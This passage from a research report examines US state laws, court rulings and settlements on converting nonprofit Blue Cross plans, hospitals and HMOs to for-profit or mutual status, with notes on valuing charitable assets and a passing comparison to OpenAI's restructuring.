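| North Dakota | Health insurers becoming nonprofit mutual insurers | Insurance commissioner | No payment required |

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 1998-3* (1998) gives the regulator the least discretion. The insurance commissioner can approve a plan's conversion only after finding that a new foundation will receive all of the plan's fair market value, and subscribers get no shares and no vote. If the foundation gets all the stock of the new company, the law conclusively presumes that it has received full value. This avoids the argument over appraisals that took up so much of the California case, but leaves the foundation with its whole endowment in one company's shares.

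The law also limits what a plan may do without converting. It may not transfer 10 percent of its assets to another business, other than a wholly owned subsidiary, or issue shares in itself or a subsidiary. Its for-profit activities may not exceed 40 percent of its revenue, or 40 percent of its assets for four consecutive quarters. The law exempts ordinary investments and some joint ventures that the commissioner approves. The commissioner can treat several smaller steps as one and order the plan to file a conversion plan within 12 months.

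Under these rules, WellPoint's 1993 stock sale would have immediately triggered a full conversion. The legislators were willing to allow conversions in return for full payment, and declared in the statute that a procedure for them was in policyholders' best interest.

New York also wrote a law for one insurer, but with a very different result. According to Community Catalyst, the law allowed only Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield to convert, and sent 5 percent of the value to a charity and 95 percent to a state-administered fund. That split is hard to reconcile with the principle that charitable wealth stays in charity.

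Arizona gives officials information but no veto. A nonprofit health-care entity must notify the attorney general and the state health director 90 days before it closes a deal. The parties then choose a hearing officer with the director's agreement, pay for a public hearing, and present a summary of how the deal affects health care and who stands to gain. The attorney general may speak at the hearing. The hearing officer then sends a report to both officials. The statute, as the Urban Institute reproduces it, doesn't provide for a decision by either of them. An attorney general who objects has to use general charity law, though the notice period leaves time to do so.

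Some legislatures protected the insurer, as Georgia's did in 1995. By August 1997 Georgia required converting hospitals to give 90 days' notice, pay a $50,000 fee and go through a public hearing, so its leniency towards Blue Cross did not reflect a general view of nonprofit assets. North Dakota's law, as GAO summarises it, lets a nonprofit health insurer become a nonprofit mutual insurer but not a for-profit company. Even if some of the insurer's assets are in a charitable trust, the change does not breach the trust, and the commissioner cannot refuse it on that ground. Policyholders then own the insurer, and the law has removed the objection an attorney general would be most likely to raise.

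### Attorneys general and insurance commissioners

The attorney general usually leads the review of hospital conversions. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *Nonprofit Hospital Conversion Laws in Other States* (2014) adds that some states also require a health department's review, and some require a court's approval. For insurers, legislatures more often chose the insurance commissioner, whose main duty is to make sure that companies can pay claims. Maryland's law assigns hospital conversions to the attorney general, who consults the health department, and conversions of insurers and HMOs to the insurance regulator.

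An attorney general and an insurance commissioner can disagree about the same conversion, because the attorney general wants the charity to receive as much as possible while the commissioner worries about money leaving an insurer that needs reserves. If the insurer is weak, the commissioner may welcome a strong buyer even at a low price. Under Kansas law, according to GAO's summary, the commissioner considers whether the insurer will still qualify for a licence, whether the buyer's finances threaten policyholders, and whether the plans are fair to policyholders and in the public interest. There is no separate test of whether a charity receives full value.

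New Hampshire's director of charitable trusts must approve any conversion of a health-care charity and check that the charity's board has met its duties. But the insurance commissioner can waive these requirements if the deal is necessary to keep a health insurer or HMO solvent. The exception makes sense for a plan that is about to fail, since an insolvent plan has few assets left for charity. But it also gives managers a reason to present their plan as weaker than it is.

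North Carolina reduces the conflict by dividing the work. The commissioner checks the new company's capital and the protection of policyholders. The attorney general approves the foundation's terms, appoints its first 11 directors from a list of nominees, and keeps the right to sue on the public's behalf. Payment in stock helps both officials, because the insurer keeps its reserves while the foundation receives the ownership. For ten years, the foundation may not set up a competing insurer without the attorney general's consent, which gives the insurer some protection as well.

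Community Catalyst's model act goes further and requires the attorney general's written consent for every conversion, with the insurance commissioner as joint reviewer when an insurer is involved. But a commissioner can be as strong a guardian as an attorney general. The same model act praises Steve Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, for reading the state's law to allow many public hearings on a proposed Blue Cross conversion. Larsen used his authority to interpret the law generously, much as Gary Mendoza did in California.

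### Nonprofits outside health care

A few statutes extend beyond health care. One of Maine's conversion laws covers all public charities, according to Community Catalyst. Georgia's general nonprofit code, which the Urban Institute quotes, covers a charity that amends its articles so that it can have shareholders. The charity must either get a court's approval or first transfer its full value, including goodwill, to whoever would have received its assets if it had dissolved. Only directors who will have no stake or job in the new company count towards the majority that must approve the change. The rule applies only when a charity amends its own articles, so a charity that instead moved its business into a subsidiary would probably avoid it.

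Elsewhere, a university, museum or research laboratory that converts comes under general charity law. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Charities Regulation 101* says that an attorney general may review even a hospital conversion under either a specific statute or *parens patriae* authority, the state's power to protect people who cannot protect themselves. *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder 2018) traces this authority to England, where courts were enforcing charitable trusts in the fifteenth century and the attorney general gradually became the main guardian of those trusts. The United States Supreme Court accepted in 1844 that such trusts were enforceable without a statute.

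Under California's hospital law, a deal cannot proceed until the attorney general consents. Under general charity law, a charity can usually proceed unless the attorney general persuades a court to stop it. Courts also give directors some latitude under the business judgment rule, which protects even a wrong decision if the directors acted with ordinary prudence and reasonably believed it was in the charity's interest. An attorney general who thinks a price is too low may therefore have to prove that the board was careless or disloyal, whereas under the hospital law the low price is itself a reason to refuse consent.

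California's attorney general has broad powers over charitable assets. Carlson and Calder count the state's law among those substantially similar to a 2011 model act, which lets an attorney general investigate charities and sue to prevent or remedy the diversion or waste of their assets, or a breach of duty by those who manage them. Under *Title 11. Law* of the California Code of Regulations, the attorney general supervises even mutual benefit corporations, which are nonprofits that serve their own members, in matters of breach of charitable trust, self-dealing, asset sales and dissolution. These corporations can also ask in advance whether the office would oppose a change to their articles as inconsistent with a charitable trust.

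California's attorney general used these general powers to review the 1996 sale of Good Samaritan Health System to Columbia/HCA, because the state's hospital law had not yet taken effect. The nonprofit code required notice of the sale, and on that basis the attorney general examined the valuation, possible gains to insiders and the use of the proceeds. GAO reports that the office found the price fair and negotiated a compromise under which the proceeds would pay for hospital and medical care for poor residents of Santa Clara County and for existing community health programmes. The sale closed before the review ended, so the state could no longer stop it. The state could still influence how the proceeds were used, because the charity that held them agreed to make no new grants until the review was finished.

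Delaware's attorney general relies more on the common law. Urban Institute cites a Delaware provision on the oversight of hospital conversions, but for other charities, the attorney general has the traditional power to supervise those who manage charitable assets and to bring abuses before the Court of Chancery. According to a standard description that Carlson and Calder quote, this power includes no right to direct a charity's daily affairs or to dictate what the court does. The common law also gave attorneys general no routine way to collect information from charities, so states began to pass registration and reporting laws, starting with New Hampshire in 1943.

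The attorney general of Delaware or California can still win major concessions by threatening to sue, because a lawsuit can delay a transaction for years. WellPoint knew this when it chose not to litigate. OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so it had to satisfy both attorneys general.

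## Deciding whether a restructuring is a conversion and whether the assets are charitable

An attorney general who receives notice of a restructuring must decide whether it is a conversion and whether the nonprofit holds any charitable assets. If the nonprofit wins on either point, the state has little basis for asking what the business is worth. Blue Cross plans across the country contested both points, and several sued their states first.

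### Moving the business into a subsidiary

Blue Cross of California never tested in court its claim that the WellPoint restructuring was not a conversion. The Blue Cross plan in St. Louis went to court over a similar structure and lost in *Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri v. Angoff* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1998). In 1994 the St. Louis insurer moved its managed-care business into a new for-profit subsidiary, RightCHOICE Managed Care. It sold about 20 percent of the subsidiary's shares to the public for $38 million and kept the rest, which carried about 95 percent of the votes. The state's insurance director approved the arrangement eight days after the formal filing.

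In the summer of 1995 the insurance department learned that the insurer had also moved out all its Medicare supplement policies, which had produced 76 percent of its underwriting gain in 1993. The nonprofit's premiums had fallen from $842 million in 1993 to $82 million in 1995, and it was losing money. RightCHOICE earned about $23.6 million in 1995 but paid no dividends, so none of that profit reached the nonprofit, its majority owner.

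The insurer had also rewritten its articles of incorporation. The day before the director's approval, it deleted the words "voluntary not for profit" from the description of its health plans. By June 1995 it had abolished its membership and declared itself a mutual benefit corporation, whose assets would go to subscribers if it dissolved. The department discovered these changes only because it had issued a subpoena in an unrelated matter.

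In March 1996 the department offered to settle for about $97 million. The insurer broke off the talks in May and asked a court to declare that it owed nothing. Judge Thomas Brown agreed in September, then reversed himself in December. Between the two rulings, a Blue Cross plan in Ohio cited part of the September ruling in its own defence, according to *Court ruling against Missouri Blues hailed as warning to non-profits*.

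The appeals court based its decision on the difference between a corporation's powers and its purposes. Missouri law gave nonprofits the power to run a business through a for-profit subsidiary, but the court held that the insurer could use that power only to further its purpose of running nonprofit health plans. A subsidiary that supported those plans would have been lawful, but RightCHOICE kept all its earnings and had told investors that the reorganisation would give it access to capital markets to expand. The judges also quoted minutes of a trustees' meeting at which a lawyer discussed how to get from a nonprofit to a for-profit company when Missouri law did not allow the insurer to convert.

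The insurer argued that the state could not attack a transaction it had approved. The court answered that the state was challenging how the insurer had operated since 1994, which the approval did not cover. In any case, a party that wants to hold a government to its earlier position must show affirmative misconduct by officials, and the insurer had shown none. This reasoning lets regulators correct a mistaken approval without unwinding a stock sale to outside investors.

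The business judgment rule did not help the insurer either, because it does not protect illegal acts. The court said the restructuring would have been illegal even if the insurer had needed it to survive, and found that it had not. RightCHOICE had described the business to investors as "not capital intensive", and at the end of 1994 it had no definite plans for its cash.

Attorney General Jay Nixon alleged that as much as $500 million had moved to RightCHOICE, which the insurer denied, according to Managed Care (1998). The court did not value the transfer or decide whether the insurer was a mutual benefit corporation. The trial judge had postponed deciding on a remedy, which could have been dissolution. The case was pending before the Missouri Supreme Court when the insurer settled in September 1998. The settlement agreement, reproduced in Law Insider's *Exhibit 99(a)*, calls the case the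 "Purposes Litigation".

Under the settlement, a new health foundation would receive 81 percent of the stock of a reorganised RightCHOICE, roughly the nonprofit's whole stake. The insurer had refused to pay $97 million, and the stock it gave up was later worth about four times as much. Under the court's reasoning, a restructuring can still be a conversion even if the nonprofit survives and keeps most of the shares, which bears on OpenAI's later claim that its nonprofit never converted.

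Some conversion laws nevertheless did not cover transfers to subsidiaries. According to a Community Catalyst study summarised in *Despite flood of new state laws on conversions* (1998), Maine's law let a nonprofit Blue Cross plan move virtually all its business into a for-profit subsidiary without paying anything to charity, even if the subsidiary planned to sell stock. Relias Media reported in 1997 that Maine's attorney general had agreed to support the plan's right to form such subsidiaries. In return, the plan agreed that at least 90 percent of its assets would benefit Maine's citizens if it ever became a stock company. That promise might have covered very little if the business had already moved to a subsidiary by then.

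### Affiliations and mutuals

Companies can also describe a merger as something else. In 2001 the Regence Group, which ran plans in four western states, proposed to "affiliate" with Health Care Service Corporation (HCSC), the mutual insurer that ran the Illinois and Texas plans. Both companies denied it was a merger. But HCSC would have appointed most members of three interlocking boards, and the same 17 people would have controlled all three companies. Regulators in Oregon and Washington ruled that the deal was a change of control, according to Consumer Reports, and Regence withdrew a week before the public hearings.

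Changing to a mutual was harder for states to deal with because it created owners. Connecticut's plan had already been a mutual since 1984 by the time it agreed to merge with Anthem, a mutual based in Indiana. The Connecticut plan maintained that it owed a duty only to its policyholders, who approved the merger overwhelmingly. "We are two mutual companies coming together," a spokesman told Relias Media.

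State senator Edith Prague wanted to know what had happened to the money the plan had built up as a nonprofit. She was right to ask, because making policyholders the owners in 1984 did not by itself prove they had a right to everything the nonprofit already held. The attorney general stood aside because Blue Cross had contributed $1 million towards the state's tobacco litigation. In December 1997 a special attorney general sued to stop Anthem from taking charitable assets out of Connecticut. According to Governing, Anthem ran advertisements threatening higher premiums if the state won. In 1999 it agreed to pay about $41 million to a foundation.

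The plan had put its total assets at about $600 million, and consumer advocates had put them at around $1 billion. Neither figure separates out the assets from before 1984, so we can't judge from them whether $41 million was a good result for the state. HCSC, which had a similar history, set aside $124.6 million for a foundation in 2002 in a settlement with Illinois's attorney general over the years before it became a mutual.

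New Jersey objected before its Blue Cross plan could convert. The plan wanted to become a mutual so that it could merge with Anthem, but the attorney general issued an opinion that charitable trust law and cy pres applied to it. The plan sued in February 1997 for a declaration that it was not a charity and never had been. It lost that spring and again on appeal in October, according to Consumer Reports, and then dropped the conversion. By objecting early, the state avoided having to recover money from a company that policyholders already regarded as theirs.

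Jim Fleming, an assistant attorney general and the main drafter of North Dakota's law on nonprofit mutuals, said the plan there kept any charitable responsibilities it already had. On payment, he told Relias Media that "no one had the stomach to make them disgorge that money".

States that waited to assert charitable claims risked losing the money to private shareholders. When Anthem became a stock company in 2001, policyholders in Connecticut, Indiana, Kentucky and Ohio were eligible for its shares. By then, attorneys general in three of those states had settled their claims. Consumer Reports' history of the Indiana plan lists no payment to charity.

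### Were the plans ever charities?

Insurers had a serious argument that their assets were not charitable. Their money came from premiums, which subscribers paid in exchange for a contractual benefit, and only subscribers could make claims. Their federal tax exemption, which Congress had since repealed, had never been the one for charities.

Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas won on these arguments. The attorney general sued in 1996 to block its merger with HCSC, and the two sides later agreed to let the merger proceed while the courts decided whether the insurer was a charity. If the courts decided it was, $350 million plus interest would go to charitable trusts or foundations. The insurer won the appeal in 2003, in the Texas Court of Appeals case *Abbott v. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas*.

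The attorney general relied on the 1939 law that authorised "charitable, benevolent and nonprofit" hospital plans, and on the plan's articles, which described it as a corporation "of charity and benevolence". The court gave more weight to the clause stating the plan's purpose, which was to provide hospital care to its members. It held that a nonprofit is not automatically a public charity if the law allows it to operate solely for its members.

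The facts also favoured the insurer. The parties had agreed that it had never received a charitable contribution or insured anyone who did not pay. It set competitive premiums, intending to make a profit, and had never been an insurer of last resort. Between 1977 and 1996, its annual gifts to charity never exceeded about 0.07 percent of revenue. Will Davis, a lawyer for the insurer, said in PLANSPONSOR's *Court* that it had been an insurance company "from day one".

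States relied mainly on history to argue that the plans' assets were charitable. "You can't ignore history," Craig Mayton, an assistant attorney general in Ohio, told Governing, pointing to the plans' charitable founding, their tax breaks and the charitable sources of their first capital. The argument about capital is probably the weakest of the three. Cleveland's plan, for example, started with $7,500 from a welfare federation but later paid it back, so an insurer could fairly compare the money to a loan.

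The point about taxes is better. Losing an exemption in 1987 does not change how a plan accumulated its wealth before then. Consumer Reports calculates that even after plans lost the exemption, the special deduction saved the Texas plan $23.9 million in federal income tax from 1987 to 1996.

The fullest ruling in a state's favor came in a case about the Blue Cross plan in Kansas City, Missouri. The plan wanted to merge with the Kansas plan, a mutual, and in 1997 it asked a court to declare it a mutual benefit corporation. A Missouri law that took effect in 1995 divided nonprofits into "mutual benefit" and "public benefit" corporations. (These public benefit corporations are nonprofits, unlike the for-profit companies now known by that name.) A public benefit corporation could merge with a mutual only if a public benefit corporation survived the merger, or if its full market value first went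 to another public benefit corporation.

To have public benefit status under the law, a nonprofit like the Kansas City plan had to have a public or charitable purpose, and its articles had to send its remaining assets to government, a charity or another public benefit corporation if it dissolved. All ten judges who took part in the Missouri Court of Appeals' decision in *BCBSKC v. Nixon* (2000) found that the plan met both conditions.

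Its finances resembled those of the Texas plan. It had relied on subscribers' dues, received no tax-deductible gifts and given an average of 0.055 percent of gross revenue to charity from 1987 to 1996. But its founding records contained much more evidence of a charitable purpose. Hospitals and doctors had set it up when charitable hospitals were failing and about 30 percent of residents who needed hospital care went without because they could not pay. Its first bylaws reserved a third of the board's seats for the general public. Later articles listed "benevolence and charity" among its purposes and promised relief to people living in its territory, whether or not they subscribed. It publicly described itself as "dedicated to the public service rather than profit".

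The insurer had also used these statements to obtain a tax exemption, which it held for thirty-three years by the court's count. The court held that the insurer could not now deny having a public purpose. In 1982 the insurer had written to the Internal Revenue Service that, to qualify for the exemption, it was adding a clause that sent any assets remaining at dissolution to tax-exempt purposes or to government. The insurer amended the clause in 1996, but the court applied the version in force on 1 July 1995, when the new law classified existing nonprofits.

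### Why the courts disagreed

The Texas and Kansas City rulings partly reflect different laws. Missouri's statute used a "public or charitable" purpose test, while the Texas court applied the common law of charity. Missouri's wider test helped the state, because an insurer that charges everyone can still promote public health. The courts also relied on different evidence. The Kansas City judges looked mainly at why the founders had organised the plan, while the Texas judges read the founding purpose narrowly and then examined how the company operated.

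The same split appears in their use of older tax cases. Courts in Illinois and Ohio had denied Blue Cross plans exemptions from state or local taxes, partly because the plans served paying members. The Missouri Court of Appeals disregarded these decisions because the plans in them were already charitable by statute, and the only issue was whether they should pay tax. The Texas Court of Appeals found substantial guidance in such cases. Missouri's approach seems better suited to a conversion. A charity that has come to operate like an ordinary business may deserve to lose its tax exemption, but if its assets also stopped being charitable, managers could remove the restrictions on them by neglecting the charity's purpose.

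Looking at substance rather than form therefore does not always favour the state. It helped the state in St. Louis, where a nonprofit had given up nearly all its nonprofit business, but not in Texas, where the trial judge found that the company had none of the attributes of a charity even though its articles used the word.

The Texas attorney general's litigation choices also mattered. He had agreed that the plan had received no donations, and he did not challenge the trial judge's findings. According to Consumer Reports, weeks after he lost the appeal his office found a history of the plan, authorised and published by the company in 1999, that described how the plan had solicited and accepted charitable gifts. The appeals court refused to reconsider, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The new evidence might not have changed the outcome, since the ruling also depended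 on the plan's members-only purpose, but a reviewer should search a nonprofit's archives before agreeing to facts about its origins.

In January 2000 a trial judge ruled that the Kansas Blue Cross plan had held charitable assets, but only from the early 1940s until 1969, when the legislature repealed the laws that had created it. The plan had sued in May 1997 to establish that it had no charitable obligations, after the attorneys general of Kansas and Missouri questioned its proposed merger with the Kansas City plan and it abandoned the merger. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas' own *Historical timeline* confirms that the repealed laws had called the plan "charitable and benevolent", and adds that it began paying property tax in 1970.

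The plan settled that August for $75 million. In 1969 it had assets of $26.5 million, but only $5.8 million after liabilities. That surplus would have had to grow by about 8.6 percent a year to reach $75 million by 2000. The settlement is therefore consistent with treating the 1969 surplus as a charitable fund that earned a good return, though the parties may have calculated it differently. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas' *Our History* emphasises that the settlement freed the insurer from any further charitable obligations. The settlement did not leave the insurer free to sell itself, and the state refused a later sale.

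The judge's ruling is unreported, but official records confirm the settlement. A Kansas statute identifies the case by number and applies the open meetings law to the resulting foundation (Kansas Legislature, 2023). In legislative minutes, Representative Joe Shriver questioned whether the attorney general could put the money in a charitable trust when, in his view, it belonged to the state (Kansas Legislature, 2001), though under the charitable trust doctrine the money did not belong to the state.

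### What the settlements paid

Most of the other disputes ended before a final court ruling. Kentucky's insurance department had approved the merger of the state's plan with Anthem without considering charitable assets. The attorney general later sued, and a judge refused to dismiss the charitable trust claims without a trial. Anthem settled seven months after that decision.

Ohio had two Blue Cross plans. One, Community Mutual, merged with Anthem in 1995, again without any protection for charitable assets, and the attorney general began investigating the next year. The other, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Ohio, had tried to sell itself to Columbia/HCA. The attorney general accused it of failing to protect the charitable assets it still held in trust after becoming a mutual, and a consent decree preserved those assets in a foundation.

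In Georgia, policyholders who answered an offer received shares in Cerulean, the Blue Cross plan's for-profit successor. Consumer groups sued, arguing that the statute behind the conversion was unconstitutional. Cerulean settled in July 1998 and announced its sale to WellPoint the same day. Policyholders who had received no shares then sued, which delayed the settlement. During the delay, WellPoint raised its offer, and the foundation's endowment grew to $124 million.

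| Plan | Question | Outcome | Sum for charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri (St. Louis) | Could a nonprofit move 80 to 90 percent of its business to a for-profit subsidiary? | Appeals court said no, 1998; settlement | 81 percent of the new company's stock |
| Missouri (Kansas City) | Did the plan have a public purpose? | Appeals court said yes, 2000 | None at the time |
| Kansas | Were the assets charitable? | Trial court said yes, up to 1969; settlement, 2000 | $75 million |
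| New Jersey | Was the plan a charity? | Two courts said yes, 1997 | None; conversion dropped |
| Kentucky | Did Anthem absorb charitable assets? | Settlement, 1999 | $45 million |
| Ohio (Community Mutual) | Did Anthem absorb charitable assets? | Settlement, 1999 | $28 million |
| Georgia | Could the plan convert without paying? | Settlement, 1998 | $70 million to $80 million, later $124 million |
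| Connecticut | Did a mutual still owe for its nonprofit years? | Settlement, 1999 | $41 million |
| Illinois | Did a mutual still owe for its nonprofit years? | Settlement, 2002 | $124.6 million |
| Texas | Was the plan a charity? | Appeals court said no, 2003 | $10 million under a separate settlement |

The Missouri and Texas rulings are public. For New Jersey, Kentucky, Ohio, Georgia and Connecticut, the table relies mainly on Consumer Reports, whose parent organisation, Consumers Union, filed a brief supporting the state in the Kansas City case. "Governing independently" gives the Connecticut figure and the lower Georgia one. Anthem paid a combined $114 million in Kentucky, Ohio and Connecticut, but no court in those three states issued a final ruling that the assets were charitable. The payments show that Anthem took the claims seriously, but a company may also pay to end a lawsuit it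 expects to win.

Policyholders sometimes claimed the money for themselves. In St. Louis, Anthony Sarkis, a subscriber since 1959, argued on behalf of a class of subscribers that the plan was a mutual benefit corporation and could not give its assets to charity without compensating them. He relied on the plan's 1995 amendment, which promised subscribers the assets if the plan dissolved. But in January 2000 the board had changed this to promise the assets to public-health organisations instead. The Missouri Court of Appeals held in *Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri v. Nixon* (2002) that Sarkis had no right to challenge the change, because only the attorney general, a director or a voting member could do so. The plan's articles and bylaws had never given subscribers a vote, which also weakened the claim that they owned it.

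### Plans that paid little or nothing

Texas's plan did not have to give its assets to charity because a court found that it was not a charity. It still paid $10 million over five years in exchange for the state letting the merger proceed. Consumer Reports describes the money as a contribution to insurance for children in low-income families. The Texas Court of Appeals noted that Wisconsin's courts had reached a similar conclusion about that state's plan in 2001, because it served people who paid premiums. Yet Wisconsin's plan also made the $250 million gift to medical schools, so political pressure or a wish for approval can sometimes produce a payment that the law might not have required.

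Nevada received much less than Colorado from the sale of their Blue Cross plans because Nevada's regulators did not value its plan in time. The two plans merged in 1996, and the Nevada plan's assets moved to Colorado. The officials responsible included an insurance commissioner who had once worked for Blue Cross. When Anthem bought the combined business three years later, it put $155 million into a Colorado foundation, while Nevada got $1.5 million for a children's health foundation.

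Governing calls this a tiny fraction of the plan's charitable value, which may be right, but nobody had established that value. The Nevada plan may have been worth little in 1996, because it owed the Colorado plan $9.8 million, a debt forgiven in the merger. Without a valuation from that year, Nevada could not show what share of Anthem's money came from its own plan.

Maryland's insurance commissioner took more care when the state's plan combined with the one in Washington, D.C. The commissioner required a financial "snapshot" of the Maryland plan before the merger closed in January 1998, and ordered that its public assets be governed by Maryland nonprofit law if it ever dissolved. When the combined company later sought to convert, Maryland, Delaware and the District each had to approve the conversion.

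## Valuing what the charity gives up

Once a state has established that a converting nonprofit holds charitable assets, someone has to value them. Unlike a listed company, a nonprofit has no share price, so the valuation depends on either an appraiser's assumptions or buyers' offers. The nonprofit's managers usually hire the appraiser, and in some early conversions those managers were also the buyers.

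### From earnings to a price

Most appraisers start with the nonprofit's earnings over the past year before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA), adjust them for anything unusual, and multiply the result by a number that reflects the risks and prospects of the business. GAO found that in the mid-1990s investment bankers commonly used a multiple of six for an independent nonprofit hospital. Heavy debt or a weak competitive position lowered the multiple.

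Suppose a hospital has adjusted earnings of $20 million and debts of $40 million. At a multiple of six, it is worth $120 million, which leaves $80 million for charity after the debts are paid. At a multiple of five, it is worth $100 million and charity gets $60 million. At eight, it is worth $160 million and charity gets $120 million. Because the debts stay the same, raising the multiple from six to eight increases the hospital's price by a third and the amount left for charity by half.

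Real buyers worked within that range. According to Consumers Union and Community Catalyst's *Is the Selling Price Too Low?* (1998), a guide for community groups, the hospital chains Columbia/HCA and Tenet typically tried to buy nonprofit hospitals at five times EBITDA, while Wall Street valued for-profit chains at eight to ten times. A chain that bought the invented hospital for $100 million could hope to add $160 million to $200 million to its value. Some of that gap may have been fair, since a large chain spreads its risks and might run the hospital more profitably. But a board that accepted five times EBITDA left the whole gain to the buyer's shareholders.

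An appraiser can also forecast the cash the business will produce each year and discount each sum, because money is worth less the later it arrives. If the cash grows at a steady rate forever, the value is next year's cash divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. If the same hospital has $12 million left next year after taxes and new equipment, and this grows by 2 percent a year, a discount rate of 12 percent gives a value of $120 million, the same as a multiple of six. A rate of 14 percent gives $100 million, and 10 percent gives $150 million. The health lawyer Tower (1997) warned in *Directors' Duty to Obtain a Fair Price* that the discount rate depends on highly subjective judgments. Hospital revenue was also hard to forecast at the time, because insurers and government kept changing how they paid.

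An appraiser can also look at comparable businesses. Tower thought recent sales were of little use for valuing hospitals, which seldom change hands, often sell when they are in financial trouble and tend to keep the terms secret. Share prices of listed companies are public but erratic. In August 1991 the stock of FHP, a California HMO company that had once been a nonprofit, fell 15.5 percent in a day after analysts at Merrill Lynch expressed worries about competition. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the stock had ranged from $8.75 to $29.75 over the previous 52 weeks. An appraiser who used FHP as a benchmark could have reached a figure more than three times as high on one date as on another.

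Finally, an appraiser can estimate the cost of replacing the nonprofit's buildings and equipment, less wear and tear. This usually gives a much lower figure because it leaves out the value of a business that already has customers and staff.

### What appraisals leave out

That omission matters most for an HMO, which may own few tangible assets besides office furniture and cash. Its main assets are its name, its contracts with doctors and hospitals, and its list of subscribers, all of which a new competitor would need years to build. Yet some regulators counted only tangible property, according to Bell's article in The American Prospect, and some valuations left out the trademark, so the new company got it for free.

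An appraisal based on earnings values a nonprofit's good name and long subscriber list only by what the nonprofit earns from them. A charity that treats patients for free or keeps its premiums low earns less than a for-profit owner could from the same assets. Bell therefore argued that an appraiser should value the organisation as a business and ignore how it performed as a charity. Tower pointed out that a town's only hospital may be worth more to its residents than any buyer would pay. That is a reason to consider carefully whether to sell, but it doesn't help set a price.

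Appraisals based on share prices also leave out the premium for control. The market price of a share is what investors pay for a small stake with no say in management. A buyer who wants to replace the managers or merge the company with another will often pay more. For example, when WellPoint's shares were trading at a little over $27, Blue Shield of California bid $45 a share for the whole company.

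Even a careful appraiser arrives at a range of values, and the buyer prefers the low end. Tower cites scholars who suspect that appraisers use their discretion to suit the managers who hired them. This risk may be greater at a nonprofit, where directors tend to be less involved in the business.

### The early HMO conversions

Consumers Union's main evidence of undervaluation was a group of HMOs that converted in the mid-1980s and soon had a far higher market value.

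| HMO | Value at conversion | Later market value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care | $100,000 (1984) | $20 million (1986) | 200 |
| PacifiCare | $360,000 (1984) | $45 million (1985) | 125 |
| Inland Health Care | $663,000 (1985) | $37.5 million (1986) | 57 |
| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4 million (1985) | $40 million (1986) | 10 |
| Foundation Health | $78 million (1984) | $302.5 million (1985) | 3.9 |
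| Family Health Plan (FHP) | $38.5 million (1984) | $135.6 million (1986) | 3.5 |

Figures from advocates need a second source, and some of these have one. Consumers Union and Community Catalyst took the numbers for PacifiCare, Inland, Foundation Health and FHP from a 1994 article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire* also puts FHP's price at $38.6 million, but dates the dispute over that price to 1985. Bell's article is the only source for the Delaware Valley and St. Louis figures.

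The ratios reflect growth as well as undervaluation, and may also include money that investors put in when a company first sold stock, which had never belonged to the charity. A rough way to separate the growth is to assume that each company grew as fast just before its first recorded market value as it did afterwards. FHP was worth $1.7 billion by 1994, so its value had risen by about 37 percent a year since 1986. At that rate it would have been worth about $72 million in 1984, nearly twice what the charity received. On this estimate, about a third of FHP's $97 million gap was undervaluation and the rest was growth.

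The same calculation for PacifiCare, which was worth $2.2 billion by 1994, gives a 1984 value of about $29 million, roughly 80 times the $360,000 that went to charity. The method is crude, since later acquisitions probably inflated both growth rates, but PacifiCare could not plausibly have grown from $360,000 to $45 million in a year. The $360,000 looks more like the value of PacifiCare's tangible assets than a price for its business.

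FHP's founder, Robert Gumbiner, defended the company's price in *FHP* (1994), an oral history that the company paid for. He said the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney set the value and the corporations commissioner accepted it. The attorney general's office sued over the price and lost at every stage, partly because the company persuaded the courts that the office had no standing. Gumbiner recalled the commissioner testifying that the state was like someone who sells a house and returns a year or two later, when it is worth more, to demand the difference from the buyer.

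The comparison with a house sale is a fair reason not to count all the later growth as the charity's loss. It is a weaker defence of the original price, because a homeowner normally advertises the house and sells it to a stranger, while FHP's buyers were the managers of the charity that was selling. If the case was decided on standing, the state's defeat is also little evidence of what FHP was worth.

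### Health Net, 1991–1992

California's Department of Corporations had cleared 28 HMO conversions by the time Health Net applied. Health Net was the state's second-largest HMO, with about 840,000 members, and in 1990 it earned $42.6 million on revenue of $886 million. Its chairman, Roger Greaves, said it needed access to investors because it had lost $60 million in 1987 and 1988, which used up two-thirds of its cash reserves.

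In March 1991 Greaves and 31 other managers filed a plan to convert Health Net and buy it, without announcing it. Ernst & Young had valued the HMO at $108 million under the department's guidelines. That was only about two and a half times the previous year's earnings, although the recent losses gave an appraiser some reason for caution. (Bell gives the valuation as $104 million and counts 33 executives.)

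The managers would pay $1.5 million of the $108 million themselves. Health Net would give a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation, $15 million in cash and pay the rest over 15 years out of its own revenue. The Los Angeles Times compared the plan to a leveraged buyout, in which the new owners buy a company mostly with borrowed money. The charity was in effect the lender, since it would wait up to 15 years to be paid in full while the managers owned the business. The managers would lose $1.5 million if Health Net defaulted and keep everything above the fixed payments if it prospered.

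Details came out in late May, and other bidders soon appeared. Pacific Mutual Life Insurance offered $135 million, and Shamrock Investments, a group of Los Angeles investors, offered $200 million. The hospital company Humana bid $225 million, and Qual-Med, an HMO company based in Colorado, bid $300 million. Blue Cross of California proposed a cashless merger and called for an independent committee to compare the offers. Bell writes that the bidding started after the department rejected the $108 million valuation. In newspaper reports from the time, the bids came before the rejection, so publicity probably did more than the regulator to start the bidding.

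The board, which the buyout group dominated, preferred the managers' offer. Greaves said that Pacific Mutual and Shamrock might interfere with Health Net's commitment to preventive care (Los Angeles Times, *Directors of Health Net Shun 2 Offers*, 1991). The company said in a statement that its competitors wanted to burden it with excessive debt (Los Angeles Times, *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*). This concern had some merit, because a higher price would have meant larger payments, but the managers' own plan also relied on debt.

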